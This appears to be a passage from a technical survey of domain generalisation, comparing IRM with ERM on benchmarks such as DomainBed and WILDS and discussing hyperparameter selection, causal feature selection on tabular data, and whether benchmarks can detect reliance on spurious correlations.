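Colored MNIST has a spurious feature that its designers added deliberately. IRM's practical value depends on how it performs on data whose environments differ for ordinary reasons, such as photographs from different cameras or patients from different hospitals. On most datasets of this kind, invariance methods have done no better than ERM. Researchers disagree about whether the problem lies with the methods or the datasets.

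### DomainBed

In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020), who had both helped to invent IRM, compared nine training methods under equal conditions. Their DomainBed software covers seven image datasets. Two of these, Colored MNIST and Rotated MNIST, use handwritten digits. In Rotated MNIST, the digits are rotated by a different angle in each environment. The other five datasets contain natural environments, such as wildlife cameras at different sites, or photographs, cartoons and sketches of the same kinds of object.

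They held out one environment at a time for testing and trained on the rest. Each method got 20 random settings of its hyperparameters (choices such as the learning rate and the penalty weight λ) for each test environment. They ran the whole study three times, which took 45,900 networks. They chose among the 20 settings by three different rules:

- Training validation: pick the setting with the highest accuracy on held-back images from the training environments.
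- Leave one out: train without each training environment in turn, and pick the setting with the highest average accuracy on the omitted ones.
- Test selection: pick the setting with the highest accuracy on images from the test environment.

The table gives average test accuracy over all seven datasets, and over the six that remain without Colored MNIST.

| Rule | ERM, seven datasets | IRM, seven datasets | ERM, six datasets | IRM, six datasets |
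|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training validation | 67.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 68.4% |
| Leave one out | 63.8% | 62.9% | 68.7% | 67.3% |
| Test selection | 68.9% | 69.2% | 70.7% | 69.0% |

No method beat ERM's seven-dataset average by more than one point under any rule. With training validation, ERM also beat the best published results on four datasets, including Office-Home (67.5% to 65.5%). Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz attribute ERM's performance to a larger network, stronger data augmentation (random crops, flips and colour changes) and careful tuning. Some of earlier papers' reported gains over ERM may therefore have come from comparing against weak versions of it, although other methods might also improve with the same techniques.

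IRM's one-point deficit under training validation comes mostly from DomainNet, where it scored 35.7% and ERM scored 41.2%. On each of the other six datasets, the two methods were within 1.3 points of each other, so IRM did little harm there but didn't help either.

### Why the rule for choosing settings matters

IRM led only when models were selected using data from the test environment, and only because of Colored MNIST, where it scored 70.2% and ERM scored 58.5%. When models were selected using validation data from the training environments, IRM scored 51.8% on Colored MNIST and ERM scored 52.0%.

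ERM can rely on colour and still score 52% because the score is an average over three choices of test environment. When the test environment is the one with reversed colours, ERM learns to use colour and gets about 10% right. For the other two choices, the training data include the reversed environment, so colour gives the right label only about half the time and ERM has to use the digit. It should then score about 73%, like a network trained on greyscale images, and the average of 73%, 73% and 10% is 52%. IRM could hardly have averaged 70.2% without also doing well on the reversed environment.

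Test selection favours IRM because λ controls whether the network uses colour or the digit. With a small λ, the network uses colour and classifies about 85% of examples in the original training environments correctly. With a large λ, it uses the digit and classifies at most 75% correctly. Choosing λ by accuracy in the training environments therefore leads to a small value, which turns IRM into ERM. Choosing it by accuracy in the reversed environment leads to a large value, but this uses the test data to find out that colour is unreliable, which IRM was supposed to do from the training environments. ERM gains less from test selection because it has no setting that trades colour against the digit so directly.

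The original Colored MNIST experiment used test results to help choose IRM's settings, so its 66.9% accuracy shows what IRM can do with a well-chosen λ, but not that a user could have found that λ without them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz argue that choosing hyperparameters is itself a learning problem, and that a method without a rule for choosing them is incomplete. They report results for hyperparameters selected using test results, but do not consider this a valid way to compare methods.

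IRM still did poorly on Colored MNIST when hyperparameters were chosen by leaving out one training environment at a time, scoring 36.3% to ERM's 34.2%. This method seems better suited to IRM because it imitates the arrival of a new environment. But with three environments and one reserved for testing, each trial run has only one to train on. The IRM constraint then excludes nothing that ERM would choose, so these runs give almost no information about the right λ. More environments would help if the spurious correlation changes enough among them.

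### How different the environments must be

*An Empirical Study of Invariant Risk Minimization* (Choe, Ham and Park, 2020) varied the conditions of Colored MNIST to see when IRMv1 works. IRMv1 did better when the spurious correlation varied more widely between training environments. It also learned an approximately invariant predictor when the true relationship was only approximately invariant. The study extended the experiment to several environments, more than two labels, and text.

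The two-bit version of Colored MNIST shows why the spread matters so much. If two environments are the same size and colour is wrong 10% of the time in one and 20% in the other, the best predictor based on colour alone is 0.7 times the colour bit. The slope that IRMv1 penalises is then 0.07 in one environment and −0.07 in the other. If the error rates are 14% and 16%, the predictor is the same but the slopes are only 0.014 and −0.014. The penalty is the square of the slope, so it is 25 times smaller, and λ would have to be 25 times larger to have the same effect.

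Sampling error makes a small slope even harder to detect. With 500 images per environment, the slope has a standard error of about 0.022, which is small enough to detect a slope of 0.07 but not one of 0.014. The strength of a spurious correlation can easily differ this little between natural environments, even if their photographs look very different.

Zhou and colleagues use a similar argument to interpret the benchmark results. Colored MNIST and Waterbirds each have a few spurious signals that change strongly between environments or groups, which suits methods that compare those environments or groups. The shifts in datasets like DomainBed's are subtler and involve many dimensions at once, so the conditions under which the problem is tractable in their theory may not hold.

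### WILDS, pretrained models and language

The *WILDS* benchmark (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020) supplied the six real-world tasks used to test the PAIR optimiser. IRMv1 did worse than ERM on all of them except toxic comment detection.

The type of shift may explain the exception. *Rethinking GA2Ms* (2026) follows earlier work in distinguishing diversity shift from correlation shift. In a diversity shift, the same process generates the data, but the test inputs come from a region the training data did not cover, as when a network trained only on photographs has to recognise sketches. In a correlation shift, a spurious correlation in the training data weakens or reverses at test time.

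IRM's penalty targets correlation shifts. A network that has never seen a sketch may lack useful features for sketches, and penalizing its use of photographic features won't create them. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that in every DomainBed dataset except Colored MNIST, the environment changes the images but probably doesn't affect which label an image should get. In toxic-comment detection, by contrast, mentions of particular social groups are a known spurious feature, and worst-group accuracy measures the harm from relying on them.

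Large pretrained models complicate these tests because a model trained on much of the web has probably already seen sketches and cartoons. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2025, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*) built datasets that separate natural images from renditions such as drawings, and trained CLIP models (networks that learn from images paired with text) on them. They concluded that training examples from the test domains explain a significant portion of CLIP's performance, and that training on web-scale data creates only an illusion of generalising to new domains. A pretrained model's high score on an old benchmark is therefore weak evidence that it would cope with a new environment.

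Researchers often treat a language model's score on a question-answering dataset from a different source as a measure of its robustness. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Prediction Shortcuts?* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) challenges this assumption by comparing such scores with direct measurements of how much the models rely on known shortcuts.

### Predicting from causal features alone

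IRM might fail to find causal features that would have worked well. Nastl and Hardt (2024), in *Do causal predictors generalize better to new domains?*, avoided this problem by choosing the features by hand. They used 16 classification tasks on tabular data about health, employment, education, benefits and politics. Existing research can help identify which columns, such as age or education, affect the target.

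A feature counts as causal only if it almost certainly affects the target and it is hard to argue that the target affects it. A wider set, called arguably causal, adds features that plausibly affect the target or that may be both cause and effect. For a diagnosis of diabetes, education and former smoking are causal. Obesity is only arguably causal, because insulin treatment can also increase weight. High blood pressure is anti-causal, meaning an effect of diabetes.

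| Task | All features | Arguably causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| Death in hospital | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

For each set of features, they trained many kinds of model, including boosted decision trees and neural networks, and tested them in the training domains and in a new one. The models with all features were the most accurate, up to statistical error, in both settings on all 16 tasks. The models with the arguably causal features came second, and those with the causal features came last.

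Lower accuracy is unsurprising with so few causal features, since five columns cannot contain as much information about a patient as 7,491. The drop in accuracy between the old and new domains is a better test of the claim that causal relationships are stable. On seven tasks, this drop was also significantly smaller with all features than with the causal ones. The causal features had a smaller drop only for deaths in hospital, where the model predicted the more common outcome for everyone. Models with the causal features did little more than this on seven tasks, including this one. The accuracy of such a model changes only when the outcome becomes more or less common, so its drop does not show whether causal relationships are stable.

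Five tasks had features that Nastl and Hardt considered anti-causal, meaning effects of the target. Adding them to the causal features also improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks. Models that used only the anti-causal features did no better than a constant prediction in the training domains and sometimes did extremely badly in the new one.

Eight tasks had enough training domains to test five invariance methods, including IRM and REx, and none of the five beat ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features. They may have learned something similar to the causal selections, or they may just have predicted poorly. Nastl and Hardt chose settings by validation accuracy in the training domains, which is unhelpful for IRM if a correlation reverses. This cannot fully explain the result, because IRM with a weak enough penalty should have matched an ordinary network trained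 on all the features. Nastl and Hardt also tried ICP on six tasks, and it returned causes on only one.

### Objections to the choice of causal features

Nastl and Hardt expected that they had misclassified some features, so they trained another 468,000 models to see whether this mattered. They removed causal features one at a time, added single features to the arguably causal set, and tried 500 random subsets per task. In all but one task, no subset clearly beat the full set of features in the new domain. The exception was predicting whether a pupil would answer a question correctly, where dropping the skill that the question tested improved accuracy. That skill is almost certainly a cause of the answer, so this result does not favour causal features.

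Machlanski, Riley and colleagues (2025), in *A Shift in Perspective on Causality in Domain Generalization*, object that the features labelled causal do not behave as the theory says causes should. In three tasks with some of the largest gaps between the two kinds of predictor, the relation to the target changed most between domains for many of the causal or arguably causal features, including place of birth and race in the income task. It hardly changed for many of the other features. Either the labels are wrong or unobserved variables affect both the features and the target. On this view, the data contained few stable causal mechanisms or unstable correlations, so the study did not test one against the other.

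They add a simulation in which

Y = a·x + s·(b·r) + noise with variance 1.

Here x is the causal feature, r is a list of other features, and s is 1 in training. If s is still 1 at test, the model with all features does better, and if s is −1, the model with x alone does better. It is easy to work out where the advantage changes hands. Suppose that r is independent of x and that b·r has mean 0 and variance V. With plenty of training data, the squared error is then

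x alone: 1 + s²V

all features: 1 + (1 − s)²V

Using all the features is better whenever s is above ½. The unstable relationship therefore has to lose more than half its strength before it pays to ignore it. If V = 1 and the relationship reverses completely, the errors are 2 and 5. (Calling r non-causal is a little odd, since r appears in the equation for Y, but the arithmetic does not depend on the name.)

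Nastl and Hardt say that their results do not contradict the theory but suggest that its assumptions rarely hold in such data, and Machlanski and colleagues also conclude that the assumptions fail here. They still disagree about what to expect elsewhere. Nastl and Hardt note that social scientists have never expected causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but did so much less in California. If the equation for the target differs between places, modularity fails, and even a predictor that uses a perfect list of causes is not protected against the change.

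They also offer a simple reason why using all the features might be best. Suppose the domains contain the same kinds of people in different proportions, and people with the same features have the same chance of each outcome in every domain. Then the best predictor that uses all the features is the same in every domain, so it makes sense to approximate it as closely as possible.

### When some causes are missing from the data

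Unobserved causes can make the observed ones a poor basis for prediction even if nobody has mislabelled anything. Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, explain this with a model in which A and B both cause Y but only B appears in the data:

Y = A + B + noise

P = A − B + noise

P does not affect Y, but it is a proxy for the missing cause A. In medicine, a laboratory measurement might be a proxy for a patient's underlying condition in the same way. A, B and both noise terms have mean 0 and variance 1. The best prediction from B alone is B itself, and the best prediction from B and P is (3B + P)/2. If we fit both predictors before anything changes and then use them in new environments, their mean squared errors are:

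| Change in the new environment | B alone | B and P |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1.5 |
| Mean of A rises by 4 | 18 | 5.5 |
| Variance of B rises by 16 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Variance of the noise in P rises by 16 | 2 | 5.5 |
| Variance of A rises by 16 | 18 | 5.5 |

The observed cause, B, is the better predictor only when the proxy becomes noisy. When the missing cause shifts, both predictors get worse, but only the proxy reflects part of the shift. Neither set of variables is best in every environment, so a method that fixes the choice in advance will sometimes use the worse set.

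Invariance can also disappear when the mean of A differs between training environments. The average of Y given B then differs by the same amount, although the equation for Y has not changed. No set of observed variables is invariant, so ICP returns nothing. In every environment, a forecaster who then uses the overall average of Y does worse than one who uses B.

Zuo and Wang propose choosing the variables afresh for each environment, using only its inputs:

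1. Fit one predictor for each candidate set of variables on the pooled training data.
2. Summarise the inputs of each training environment, for example by their variances and correlations.
3. Learn a rule that uses the summary to choose the set with the lowest error.
4. In a new environment, compute the summary from unlabelled data and apply the rule.

In the example, the rule could learn to drop P when P varies much more than B. In the last two rows of the table, an increase of 16 in the variance of A and the same increase in the noise of P have identical effects on B and P but require opposite choices. Neither this rule nor any other method can tell them apart without labels or outside knowledge. The rule also needs training environments in which the proxy sometimes fails.

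One test of the method used 17,379 hourly records of bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., with each of 730 days as an environment. The task was to predict a transformed rental count from four weather variables. A second test used census records to predict the logarithm of income, with the American states and Puerto Rico as environments. The last row of the table is for a more flexible model, which lets the weight on every variable change with the summary.

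| Method | Bicycle rentals: squared error | Income: squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary regression on all variables | 35.08 | 0.6165 |
| ICP | 47.44 | Too slow to run |
| Choosing variables by environment | 33.78 | 0.6140 |
| Changing every weight by environment | 30.37 | 0.6134 |

ICP selected no variables in any round of the rental test, so it could only predict the average. Choosing variables by environment reduced the error of ordinary regression by only about 4% on the rentals and less than 1% on incomes. The income differences were small compared with the variation between groups of states. The more flexible model did better still.

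That model is riskier in an unfamiliar environment. When Zuo and Wang replaced the learned summary of each state with a fixed one, the model's average error on incomes rose to 1.18, mainly because its error for Alaska was 24.11. Ordinary regression had an error of 0.78 for Alaska, and the variable-choosing method had an error of 0.89. Alaska's summary lay far outside the range of the training states, so the model had to extrapolate all its weights.

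### Whether the benchmarks can detect reliance on spurious features

On many benchmarks, the models that are most accurate in the training environments are also the most accurate in new ones, a pattern called accuracy on the line. In *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) disagree with some researchers who take this pattern as a sign that spurious correlations seldom matter in practice. They argue that if a spurious correlation broke down in the test environment, models that exploited it would gain accuracy in training and lose it at test. When the two accuracies rise together, the test environment probably contains no such breakdown, so the benchmark cannot show the advantage of a method that avoids spurious features.

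They derived necessary and sufficient conditions for a shift to expose a model's reliance on spurious features, and proved that accuracy on the line disappears when these conditions hold. They then checked widely used datasets and found that most still show accuracy on the line. Stanford HAI's *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of the work for general readers, says that these included image datasets from DomainBed and WILDS. They also found spurious correlations in the online comments used for the toxic-comment task, the only WILDS task where IRMv1 had clearly beaten ERM.

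The usual benchmarks may miss the kind of failure Stanford HAI describes in a medical model. The model learned to recognise collapsed lungs from X-rays, many of which showed a chest tube, which doctors insert as treatment after the diagnosis. It can therefore score well on images from any hospital that treats its patients before taking the X-ray, but miss the untreated patients who most need a diagnosis.

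Pooling test examples can hide the same problem. Suppose that 80% of a test set resembles the training data and that a spurious correlation reverses in the other 20%. A new model raises accuracy on the first group from 80% to 90% but lowers it on the second from 50% to 30%. Overall accuracy still rises, from 74% to 78%. In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) searched common benchmarks for subsets like the second group. They found some on which models that were more accurate on the training distribution were less accurate, and these subsets sometimes made up more than half of the test set. Such a search could find subsets like these by chance, but the examples in them also had something recognisable in common, which makes chance a less likely explanation.

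This reply undermines any conclusion from benchmark averages that spurious correlations are harmless or that invariance could never help. It doesn't strengthen the case for IRM, because a test that cannot reveal an advantage is not evidence that the advantage exists. On Colored MNIST, which does contain a reversal, IRM still led ERM by only about two points at most when Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose its settings without test data. For users whose new environments will differ in the ways the benchmark environments do, the benchmarks remain a fair guide, and well-tuned ERM on all the available features is a sensible default.

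Better tests would need real shifts that break a correlation. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues suggest looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic. Nastl and Hardt think it is up to advocates of causal methods to find datasets where those methods succeed. They mention two candidates: predicting deaths from pneumonia outside hospitals, and predicting deaths in hospital after a change in the electronic records system.

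Such datasets would make choosing settings harder. Training validation works when accuracy in the training environments predicts accuracy in new ones, which is what accuracy on the line means. When a spurious correlation reverses, the setting with the best validation score probably relies on that correlation most. Stanford HAI reports that the team advises considering other criteria in that case, but a user without any data from the new environment would still need a reason to prefer one criterion to another.
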